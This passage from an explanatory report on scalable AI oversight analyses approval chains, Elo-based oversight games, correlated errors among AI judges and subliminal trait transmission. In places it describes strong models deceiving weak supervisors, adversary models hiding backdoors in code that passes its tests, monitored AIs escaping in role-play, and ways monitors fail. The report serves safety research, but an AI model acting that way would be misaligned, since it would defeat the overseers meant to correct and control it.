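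All these tasks also have known answers, which made the experiments easier to control. Lee and colleagues, for example, found that the model could reach long problems in far fewer rounds if it skipped ahead to every length at which it was already more than 99 percent accurate. They needed correct answers to identify those lengths. There is even less evidence about approval chains, because Engels and colleagues calculated the failure rates of whole chains without running them.

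Most of the experiments also gave the models no reason to mislead their supervisors. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), a partial exception, examined whether a strong model can appear well behaved on matters its weak supervisor understands while misbehaving on matters the supervisor does not understand. When the strong model was Mistral-7B, putting an intermediate model between it and the weak supervisor consistently lowered the paper's measure of such deception, probably because the intermediate model understands some cases that the weak one does not. The extra link did not eliminate the deception, and these chains had only two links.

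## How the capability gap between links sets the best length of the chain

A developer who wants to supervise a much stronger model through an approval chain has to choose how many links to use. With few links, each overseer faces a far more capable model and will probably fail. Adding links makes each overseer's job easier but creates more places where the chain can fail. In the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, three small steps worked better than one large one, but those experiments used a label chain rather than an approval chain.

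Engels and colleagues estimated the best length for approval chains. They had models play games in which one supervises another, measured how the results depended on the models' abilities, and used those measurements to calculate how whole chains would perform. They found that a chain can be much safer than a single link, but only if overseers have an advantage over adversaries of the same general ability.

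### Rating overseers and adversaries

Each game has an overseer and an adversary, which Engels and colleagues call the Guard and the Houdini. They rated both with Elo, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the adversary's rating is d points above the overseer's, then

overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its adversary succeeds half the time. One 200 points behind succeeds 24 percent of the time, and one 400 points behind succeeds 9 percent. If the overseer is d points behind, the odds of failure (the chance of failure divided by the chance of success) are 10^(d/400), so every extra 400 points multiplies them by ten.

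A model that is good at catching deception may be poor at deceiving, so each model has a separate score for each role in each game. Engels and colleagues tested 15 language models in both roles and calculated the scores from the resulting 15-by-15 table of win rates for each game.

They then compared the game scores with general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. They expected the relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability, a model can barely play the game, so its score stays flat. Above that level, the score rises in a straight line. It levels off when the model plays as well as the game allows, as any competent player does in noughts and crosses. The slope of the middle part is the number of game points a model gains for each extra arena point.

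Engels and colleagues first checked this shape on a simple game in which two players take turns counting up, each saying one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. The models' scores in this game had all three parts of the shape. Scores in the oversight games did not always have all three, so the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide which parts to include in each fit.

### What the four games score

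The table shows when the overseer succeeds in each game and how the two scores change with general ability. The last column gives the best chain's estimated success rate across a gap of 400 arena points, taken from the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper by Engels and colleagues.

| Game | The overseer succeeds if | Overseer's score | Adversary's score | Chain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | it picks the correct answer | rises | stays about level | 51.7% |
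| Mafia | the group votes out its hidden opponent | rises | rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | it flags a program with a hidden fault, or the adversary fails to make one that works | barely rises | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | the AI it monitors has not escaped by the end | rises | rises slowly, if at all | 9.4% |

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and the overseer acts as judge. Some questions are about an article that the judge can't read. Stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, but on the fourth, scores for both roles were mostly flat. The debaters' scores may have stayed level because one debater always argues for the correct answer, so stronger debaters improve the case for both sides.

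Mafia is a party game in which five players try to identify a sixth who secretly works against them. Wargames is a role-play about a fictional AI company, and a third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, decides the outcome.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary has to change a program so that it passes its existing tests but gives a wrong output for some input. The slope in this game is steep mainly because stronger adversaries met both conditions more often. When an altered program did meet both, a given overseer was no more likely to miss the fault if a stronger model had put it there. The slope could therefore flatten once models nearly always meet both conditions.

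### From single games to a chain

Suppose the first overseer and the strongest model are 400 arena points apart and the chain has two links. The model halfway between them is the adversary in the first link and the overseer in the second, and its score in that role counts at each link.

If the links are independent, the product rule gives the chain's chance of success:

p(n) = 1/(1 + 10^(d₁/400)) × 1/(1 + 10^(d₂/400)) × … × 1/(1 + 10^(dₙ/400))

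Here d₁ is the adversary's lead in game points at the first link, d₂ its lead at the second, and so on. Engels and colleagues divided the total gap into equal steps, tried different numbers of links, and kept the number with the highest chance of success. The table therefore shows the percentages for the best chain in each game. At a gap of around 1,000 points, even the best chain had almost no chance of success in any of the games.

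Debate's overall success rate of 51.7 percent is only slightly better than a developer could get from a single link with a judge who guesses between two answers and is right about half the time. The judge at each link may still have done much better than chance, since two links that each succeed 72 percent of the time would give the same total. The Elo formula also lets a judge's success rate fall towards zero as the debaters improve, even though a judge who ignored the debate and guessed would still be right half the time.

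### The best length when overseers have the advantage

A simple formula gives the best number of links if both slopes are 1 and the overseer has a strong advantage. Let c be the odds of failure when the overseer and the adversary have the same general ability. If c is 0.001, the overseer fails about once in a thousand such contests, which corresponds to a lead of 1,200 game points.

Let G be the total gap in arena points. With n equal links, each adversary is G/n points above its overseer, so the odds of failure at each link are c × 10^(G/400n). When these odds are small, the chance that the chain fails is about

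F(n) = n × c × 10^(G/400n)

Adding links increases the factor n but reduces the exponent. To find the minimum, take the logarithm of F(n), differentiate it with respect to n, and set the result to zero:

1/n − G ln(10)/(400n²) = 0

n = G ln(10)/400

The best step, G/n, is 400/ln(10), or about 174 arena points. At that step the factor 10^(G/400n) equals e, so each link is about 2.7 times as likely to fail as it would be with no capability gap. The best step does not depend on c as long as failures are rare, but it does depend on the slopes. If both slopes were 0.5, so that an arena point was worth half a game point, the best step would be twice as long.

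For c = 0.001 and a total gap of 800 points, the exact product gives these results:

| Links | Arena points per link | Chance that the chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9.09% |
| 2 | 400 | 1.97% |
| 3 | 267 | 1.38% |
| 5 | 160 | 1.25% |
| 10 | 80 | 1.57% |
| 20 | 40 | 2.48% |

According to the formula, the failure rate is lowest at 4.6 links. The exact number matters little, since any chain of three to eight links fails less than 1.5 percent of the time. Too few links is worse than too many. A single link fails more than seven times as often as a chain of five, while a chain of twenty fails only twice as often.

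With equal slopes, equal steps are also the best way to divide the gap. Shortening one link means lengthening another, and the longer link's risk rises by more than the shorter link's risk falls.

A chain makes the biggest difference when the total gap is wide. The next table uses the same c.

| Total gap | Failure with one link | Best number of links | Failure with that number |
|---|---|---|---|
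| 400 | 1.0% | 2 | 0.6% |
| 800 | 9.1% | 5 | 1.2% |
| 1,600 | 90.9% | 9 | 2.5% |
| 2,400 | 99.9% | 14 | 3.7% |

The odds of failure grow exponentially with the gap if the chain has only one link. With the best number of links, the chance of failure is about e × c × G/174, so it grows linearly, which is far slower. It still approaches 100 percent as the gap grows, because every further 174 points requires another link that can fail.

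A five-link chain spanning a gap of 800 points would need a c of about 0.000008 to meet the nuclear-style target of less than one failure in 10,000 runs. This means its overseers could fail only about once in 125,000 contests with adversaries of equal general ability.

Some failures have nothing to do with the capability gap. A company might load the wrong test results or install a different version of a model from the one it examined. These failures make the best chain shorter. If they add half a percentage point to each link's failure rate in the example with an 800-point gap, the best number of links falls from five to three and the chain's total failure rate rises to about 2.9 percent.

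### When one link is best

An overseer with a smaller advantage may do better with a single link. Write x for 10^(G/800). The odds of failure are then c × x² for one link that covers the whole gap, and c × x for each of two links that share it. Two links are safer than one if

(1 + cx)² < 1 + cx²

Multiplying out the left side and dividing by cx reduces this to

x > 2/(1 − c), provided that c is below 1

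A second link helps only if the total gap exceeds a threshold, which rises with c. The threshold is about 241 points when c is very small, 482 when c is 0.5 (the overseer beats an adversary of equal ability two times in three), and 1,040 when c is 0.9. If two links are no better than one, longer chains are no better than one link either.

When c is 1 or more, the adversary does at least as well as an overseer of the same ability, and a second link never helps. In an even game (c = 1) with a gap of 400 points, one link succeeds 9.1 percent of the time, two links 5.8 percent, and four links 1.7 percent. In simulations by Engels and colleagues, one link also appeared always to be best in games that favour the adversary. A single link is then the best chain but still a poor one, and a developer would do better to find a different way of overseeing the model.

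In the simulations, a wider gap in general ability also makes the chain safer if the strongest model's lead in game points stays the same. Suppose the strongest model's score as an adversary equals the first overseer's score as an overseer, so that one link would succeed half the time. If the two models are 400 arena points apart, the best chain has two links and succeeds 58 percent of the time. If they are 1,200 points apart, it has seven links and succeeds 98 percent of the time. In the second case, adversaries lose much more of their skill as their general ability falls, so the first overseer is far ahead of adversaries at its own level, which leaves room for many easy steps.

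### Why the slopes matter more than the length

In these examples, c stays the same all the way along the chain because the two slopes are equal. If they differ, each link is a little safer or a little more dangerous than the one before. Let w be the overseer's slope and v the adversary's. For an overseer that is y arena points above the first overseer, and an adversary s points above that, the odds of failure are

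c × 10^((v × s − (w − v) × y)/400)

The adversary's slope, v, determines how much a large step in capability harms oversight. If v were zero, the strongest model would be no harder to oversee than the weakest, so a single link would be best for any capability gap. In Debate, v is close to zero.

The difference between the slopes, w − v, determines what happens further up the chain. The table gives the chance of failure for steps of 200 points when c starts at 0.001 and the adversary's slope is 1. The first link fails 0.3 percent of the time in every row.

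| Overseer's slope | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links | As links are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | approaches a limit of about 1.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.6% | 3.1% | 6.1% | grows by about 0.3 points per link at first |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 10.3% | 67.8% | grows faster and faster until failure is likely |

When the overseer's slope is steeper, the odds of failure shrink by the same factor at each link, so their total stays bounded however many links there are. Of the three cases, this is the only one where a long approval chain can be safe. When the adversary's slope is steeper, the odds grow by the same factor at each link, and by the twentieth link the overseer fails a fifth of the time. Changing the number of links would not make that chain safe, because twenty is already close to the best number for a gap of 4,000 points.

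The best place for extra checking also depends on the overseer's slope. At a slope of 1.2, about two-thirds of the total risk comes from the first five links. At 0.8, most of it comes from the last few links, where people are least able to step in.

Three of the four games had the favourable pattern, with a steeper slope for the overseer, and in these the best number of links increased with the gap. In Backdoor Code, overseers had the advantage at low ability but gained little as they improved, so two links were best over a middle range of gaps and one was best for wide gaps.

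Mafia and Wargames had favourable slopes but still produced poor results, because a steep slope helps later overseers but the first overseer still has to succeed. If c had been 0.001 in these games, a chain across 400 points would have succeeded about 99 percent of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend designing oversight methods that give overseers a higher starting score as well as a steeper slope.

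### How far to trust the estimates

The success rates are extrapolations. The arena ratings that Engels and colleagues list run from 1,103 to 1,377, so no two models are 400 points apart. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest adversaries won only about half their games against the weakest overseers. The estimate of 10.0 percent comes from extending the adversary's steep line to a wider gap than the games covered. The calculation also assumes that neither side has reached its ceiling. If overseers reached theirs first, favourable slopes would become unfavourable.

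Engels and colleagues tested only single links, and their calculation treats the links as independent. A real link also requires much more than winning one game. In debate, for example, a judge can pick the right answer to one question without establishing that the debaters are fit to supervise other models.

Engels and colleagues instructed the adversary models to deceive rather than training them to, partly because many of the models could be trained only by their developers. They acknowledge that this may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. In Wargames, a model that can describe an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out, so the high escape rates do not measure a real danger.

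Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of general ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes systematic problems with Chatbot Arena, some of which may have built up through design choices and concessions to large providers. According to research cited in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), a single Elo score can give too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual correctness. Match results can also fail to be transitive, so model A can usually beat B and B can usually beat C without A usually beating C. In that case, no single number per model can predict all the results, but the chain formula relies on such numbers at every link.

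Changes in the ratings over time are a smaller problem. *CHARM* (2025), which uses arena ratings to correct other models' scores, reports that two models' ratings rose by 43 and 62 points between two dates. The chain formula uses only the difference between ratings, which changed by 19 points. With slopes of 1, this would change the odds of failure by about 12 percent.

A more serious difficulty is that two pairs of models with similar gaps in ability can give very different results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of it acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the judge decided whether the answer was correct. The study compared this with a version without a critic, using a score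 that weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers equally.

In one pairing, the critic, which was the stronger model, solved 74 percent of the programming problems by itself and the judge solved 65 percent. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 or 14 points, depending on the prompt. In another pairing, the models solved 68 and 59 percent, almost the same gap, but the critic made no significant difference. The three pairings in which the critic helped differed from the other two in whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and whether the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because there were only five pairings.

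The results also suggest that a wider gap can sometimes help the overseer. In the pairing with the widest gap, the stronger model solved 62.5 percent of the logic puzzles and the judge solved 12.5 percent. The stronger model, acting as critic, raised the judge's score by 14 points. A much stronger critic can find mistakes that the judge would miss. However, this critic was free to take whichever side it believed, so the experiment did not test a critic that was trying to mislead the judge.

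None of the four games had a human overseer, so the fitted lines do not cover the first link of a chain that starts with people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about that link. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debate raised their accuracy from 41 to 58 percent, which still left them wrong about two times in five.

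Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85 percent. After the debates, GPT-5.2 rose to 90 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79 percent, although the fall could have been due to chance. Carro and colleagues used the same debaters throughout, so they did not measure slopes. Still, a line that predicts a judge's success from its general ability would miss differences like this.

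The slopes also depend on how the overseer checks. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested every pairing of four sizes of the Qwen-2.5 model, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with one model judging whether another had behaved deceptively. When the judge only read the record of the other model's actions, its accuracy fell substantially as that model got larger. When the judge instead extracted facts from the record and a logic program determined whether together they amounted to deception, accuracy stayed above 90 percent for every size, and even the smallest judge did well on the largest model.

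If an adversary's advantage does not grow with its ability, a single link can span a wide capability gap, so a chain is unnecessary. Applying rules to facts extracted by a judge can do this only where developers can define deception in precise rules and the judge extracts the facts correctly. A stronger model might still learn to leave misleading facts in the record.

Engels and colleagues say that whether such oversight will work in practice depends on the slopes and starting scores of the methods developers plan to use. There is little to measure so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported in October 2026 that no leading AI company had been documented using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

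## Correlated errors between links and between checkers

Instruments calibrated against the same standard share that standard's error. JCGM gives the example of a laboratory that calibrates ten resistors of about 1,000 ohms each against one standard resistor, whose value has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm. The comparisons add almost no uncertainty. The laboratory then connects the ten in series to make a reference resistance of 10,000 ohms. The formula for independent errors gives an uncertainty of √10 × 0.1, or 0.32 ohm, but the correct figure is 1 ohm. If the standard's stated value is 0.1 ohm too high, all ten resistors have that same error, and the errors add up to 1 ohm instead of partly cancelling.

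AI overseers can share errors because they learned from similar text or because one trained on another's labels. If several links must all succeed, the chain fails less often when their failures coincide than when they occur separately. But shared errors among checkers that back each other up at one link remove much of the protection the extra checkers should add.

### The propagation law with correlation

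The correlation coefficient r describes how closely two errors move together. It is 1 if they always rise and fall in proportion, 0 if they are independent, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. The full law of propagation adds a term for each pair of inputs:

u² = Σ (cᵢuᵢ)² + 2 Σ cᵢcⱼuᵢuⱼrᵢⱼ

The first sum is the formula for independent inputs, and the second covers every pair of inputs once. For the resistors, every c and every r is 1 and every u is 0.1 ohm. The first sum is 0.1. The 45 pairs add 2 × 45 × 0.01, or 0.9, so u² is 1, and the formula for independent inputs leaves out nine-tenths of it.

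Correlation can also reduce uncertainty. If the laboratory subtracts one resistor's value from another's, the two coefficients have opposite signs and the shared error cancels, as it did for two objects weighed on the same balance.

JCGM suggests removing the correlation by listing the common cause as a separate input. The reference resistance depends on the standard ten times over, so the standard gets one entry in the budget with a sensitivity coefficient of 10, and it contributes the full 1 ohm. A developer could do the same for an oversight chain by making one large entry for a gap in the training data that all the models share, instead of a small entry for each model. This works only for common causes the developer knows about.

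### Links in series and checkers in parallel

If two overseers fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the software company has two models check each change and installs it only if both approve. Each model misses 10 percent of faulty changes. A faulty change gets through only if both miss it, which happens 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent. Suppose instead that two links of an approval chain each fail 10 percent of the time. The chain fails if either link does, so its failure probability is the sum of the links' failure probabilities, p₁ + p₂, minus the probability that both fail.

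| Correlation | Both checkers miss a fault | At least one of two links fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The difference grows with the number of links. The earlier chain of five links, each failing 5 percent of the time, fails 22.6 percent of the time if the failures are independent, as Engels and colleagues assume, and 5 percent of the time if they are perfectly correlated.

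Whatever the correlation between links, a chain's failure probability lies between that of its worst link and the sum for all its links. The chance that all k checkers miss an error also has limits that hold whatever the correlation. It is at most the miss rate of the best checker and at least the sum of the k miss rates minus (k − 1). For reasonably good checkers, that lower limit is negative, so the chance could be zero.

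A real chain could have both arrangements. Suppose a chain has five links, each with two checkers that miss 5 percent of bad models. If all ten checkers are independent, the chain fails 1.2 percent of the time. If the errors of the two checkers at each link have a correlation of 0.5 and the links are independent of each other, it fails 12.5 percent of the time, ten times as often.

If all ten checkers have exactly the same blind spot, the chain fails 5 percent of the time. That is better than 12.5 percent, but these failures are harder to notice because no checker flags them. If the company runs the chain again on the same models, it will fail in the same way.

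### A floor under averaging

Suppose k judges score the same work, each with a standard uncertainty of σ, and every pair of judges has correlation r. The propagation law gives the uncertainty of their average score:

u² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/k)

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the uncertainty can never fall below σ√r. If σ is 6 points and r is 0.25, the minimum is 3 points. Four correlated judges would then have an uncertainty of 4.0 points and a hundred would have 3.04, whereas four independent judges would have 3.

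Statisticians express the same loss as an effective number of judges, which is how many independent judges would give an equally precise average:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This can never exceed 1/r, so a panel with a correlation of 0.25 is worth at most four independent judges, however large it is.

The formula leaves out any bias that is the same on every item, because correlation depends only on how errors vary from item to item. Ten judges that all score everything three points too high could have a correlation of zero, and their average would still be three points too high.

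### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. For 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if models picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

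More accurate models had more errors in common. On HELM, the share of wrong answers that two models had in common was about 14 percentage points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the increases were 5 points for greater accuracy, 7 for the same company and 8 for the same architecture.

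Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a similarity measure called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and both would give the same wrong answer on another 1.3 percent, so they would agree on 65.3 percent. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

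Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models were more similar. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

Better models' errors may be more correlated because the models lose their individual errors faster than their shared ones, as *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, assumes. They need not have acquired new shared errors. Suppose every model gets the same 4 percent of questions wrong, and each model also gets 20 percent of the others wrong independently. Each model is then wrong 23.2 percent of the time, two models are both wrong 7.8 percent of the time, and their errors have a correlation of 0.14. If the 20 percent falls to 2 percent, each model is wrong 5.9 percent of the time, both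 are wrong 4.0 percent of the time, and the correlation rises to 0.66.

In this example, two checkers together become more reliable even as their errors grow more correlated. However, the second checker adds less over time, because at first it catches two-thirds of the errors the first one misses, and later only about a third.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

An overseer can also share errors with the model it oversees. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama answered 51 percent correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

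Across the nine judges, the average correlation between a model's score and its similarity to the judge was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble a good judge. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues tested a simpler kind of judge by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer whenever its own answer is wrong. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

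In an oversight chain, the overseer is normally the weaker model. If it is right 80 percent of the time and grades answers by whether they match its own, a perfect model scores 80 percent and an exact copy of the overseer scores 100 percent. Training on these scores would reward the stronger model for copying the overseer's mistakes. An overseer that can check an answer without solving the problem itself could avoid some of this.

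Similarity also affects how much a student learns from a weak supervisor's labels. Goel and colleagues trained 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and found that students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisor before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy, so similarity itself probably explains only a modest part of the variation in gains.

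A different supervisor can help because it knows things that the student doesn't. The table gives the average accuracy at each stage.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the student trained on correct answers got right | 89.2% |

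The usual ceiling for calculating PGR is the 86.3 percent in the fourth row, but a student that combined its own knowledge with its supervisor's could in principle reach 89.2 percent. Students trained on the weak labels correctly answered 42 percent of the questions that only the supervisor had known, although some of those answers would have been lucky guesses because the questions were yes-or-no. If models become more alike along a chain, supervisors later in the chain will have less of this extra knowledge to pass on.

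These results are correlations. To show that similarity causes the smaller gains, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its supervisor without changing its ability, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

### What newer measurements add

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families tasks such as deciding whether one statement follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

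Kohli's figures may overstate the problem. The ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 people, and the sample deliberately included items on which people disagreed. If all nine models read an ambiguous sentence in the same reasonable way, but the majority read it differently, that counts as nine mistakes.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two replies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8 percent of the time are both wrong on 4.8 percent of items, compared with 0.6 percent if their errors were independent. The errors of five smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.20, but those models were right 66 percent of the time.

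Correlation was even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But even very good forecasters would have correlated errors on this measure, because they would all give a low probability to an unlikely event that then happened.

Models often make the same mistake because they share an assumption. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), every model on a panel gave the same wrong answer to 4 of 198 science problems, and in each case the models had applied the same convention or rule of thumb. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge, language models and specialised decision models, but its data could not show whether the cause was similar training, literal reading of the instructions,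 or disagreement among the human raters.

### Disputes over how to measure it

Researchers disagree about how much agreement to expect by chance. The 33 percent baseline for Helm assumes that a model that errs is equally likely to pick any of the three wrong answers. If 70 percent of the models that err picked one wrong answer and 15 percent picked each of the others, two independent models that were both wrong would agree 53.5 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), which is not far below the 60 percent that Kim and colleagues found.

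Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that CAPA counts agreement on right answers, when what matters for a backup is whether models fail together. They used the other models in their study to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. With this stricter baseline, pairs of models still shared more failures than chance would produce. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a baseline that allows for each model's preferred options. The excess agreement it found between GPT-4.1 and Claude was not statistically significant, but the test had only 12 shared wrong answers to work with.

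A fault that misleads every checker into approving is as dangerous to the company as one they all miss because of similar training. The cause matters when the company tries to fix the problem, because switching to another developer's model will not help much if the question itself misleads almost any model.

Frequent disagreement between models is not evidence that their errors are independent. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reports that pairs of models disagreed on 16 to 76 percent of the questions in one benchmark, and that even models with very similar accuracy disagreed substantially. The two models in the CAPA example disagree on 20 percent of questions and still have a CAPA similarity of 0.42.

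An average correlation can also hide a small group of judges that fail together. In one test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the correct answers on items where a group of judges with a known bias had supported the other reply. The average correlation among all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent. Yet even on the items where the judges agreed most, the majority was right only 79 percent of the time.

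### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training one model on another's output can also make the two alike in ways that aren't visible in the output. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of numbers. They filter out every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student can become much more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

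In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. A theorem of theirs helps explain why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and a small change Δ to these weights gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how each output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

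Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, the step either moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves its position along that direction unchanged, whatever the input. This argument no longer applies if the two models start with different weights, because they then respond differently to the same change.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, repeated the step ten times. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy on its number lists, another on that model's lists, and so on. The original teacher mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The next model did so in 56 percent of its answers and the tenth in 21 percent. The base model, which had none of this training, never did.

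The first step again predicted the later ones poorly. If every model had kept 56 percent of its teacher's rate, as in the first step, the tenth would have mentioned owls in 0.3 percent of its answers. After the first step, models kept about 90 percent on average.

Testing the models' behaviour could miss the trait. When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions from training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls. Their internal activity was still shifted toward that of the owl-loving teachers, and adding that shift to the untouched base model made it mention owls in about 19 percent of answers.

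These results come from three chains, two of which Vo and colleagues chose because most of the teacher's number lists passed the filter. The trait was harmless, and every model was the same size. Nief and colleagues also consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

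In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model. They also found a much weaker effect between different models. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any student in a control group, and the median increase among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above all controls | Median increase |
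|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar difference for larger models. A Qwen student trained on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent.

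The risk for successive models of one family depends on how much they share. If the company makes A, B, C and D by training the same base model further each time, a trait in A could reach D through labels unrelated to that trait. Inspecting the labels would not reveal the trait, and A might not recognise a fault in B that it shares. If the company pretrains each model from scratch at a larger size, this kind of transmission is probably much weaker. Ordinary label errors can still pass down the chain in both cases.

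### What different overseers cost in accuracy

Choosing overseers from different companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate.

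The table shows the results of Hossain and colleagues' majority votes on two sets of paired replies, one on general quality and one on safety. The mixed panel combined six leading models with five small ones.

| Panel | Effective number, general | Majority correct, general | Effective number, safety | Majority correct, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
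| GPT, Claude and Grok | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Mixed panel of eleven | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On general quality, the three leading models did slightly better without the small ones, because the small models added many wrong votes. On safety, where the leading models were only a little more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel did best. Both differences are small, about seven items out of 400 and ten out of 300. Weaker judges also lowered the accuracy of Kohli's panel, which was almost level with its best single judge on one set of questions and worse on the other two, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

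A weaker but different overseer may be more useful for flagging possible errors than for casting a vote. Suppose the company's main checker is wrong on 8 percent of faulty changes and 8 percent of sound ones, and the company installs a change only if a second checker also approves it. The table applies the error rates and correlations from Hossain and colleagues to this case.

| Second checker | Its error rate | Correlation with the main checker | Faulty changes that pass | Sound changes blocked |
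|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 11% |
| A small open model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 38% |

The small model catches more of the faults that the main checker misses, even though it is wrong four times as often. But using it means the company must review or abandon more than a third of its sound changes. That could be worthwhile when approving the next overseer, which happens rarely and matters a lot, but not for thousands of routine software changes.

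In an approval chain, the company gains most from using different checkers at the same link. Making the links less alike would not reduce the total failure rate unless it also made individual links more reliable. In a label chain, a supervisor that differs from its student can help if the difference comes from extra knowledge and not just extra mistakes. There are fewer models to choose from further up the chain, because few are capable enough to oversee the next one, and the most capable models tend to be the most alike.

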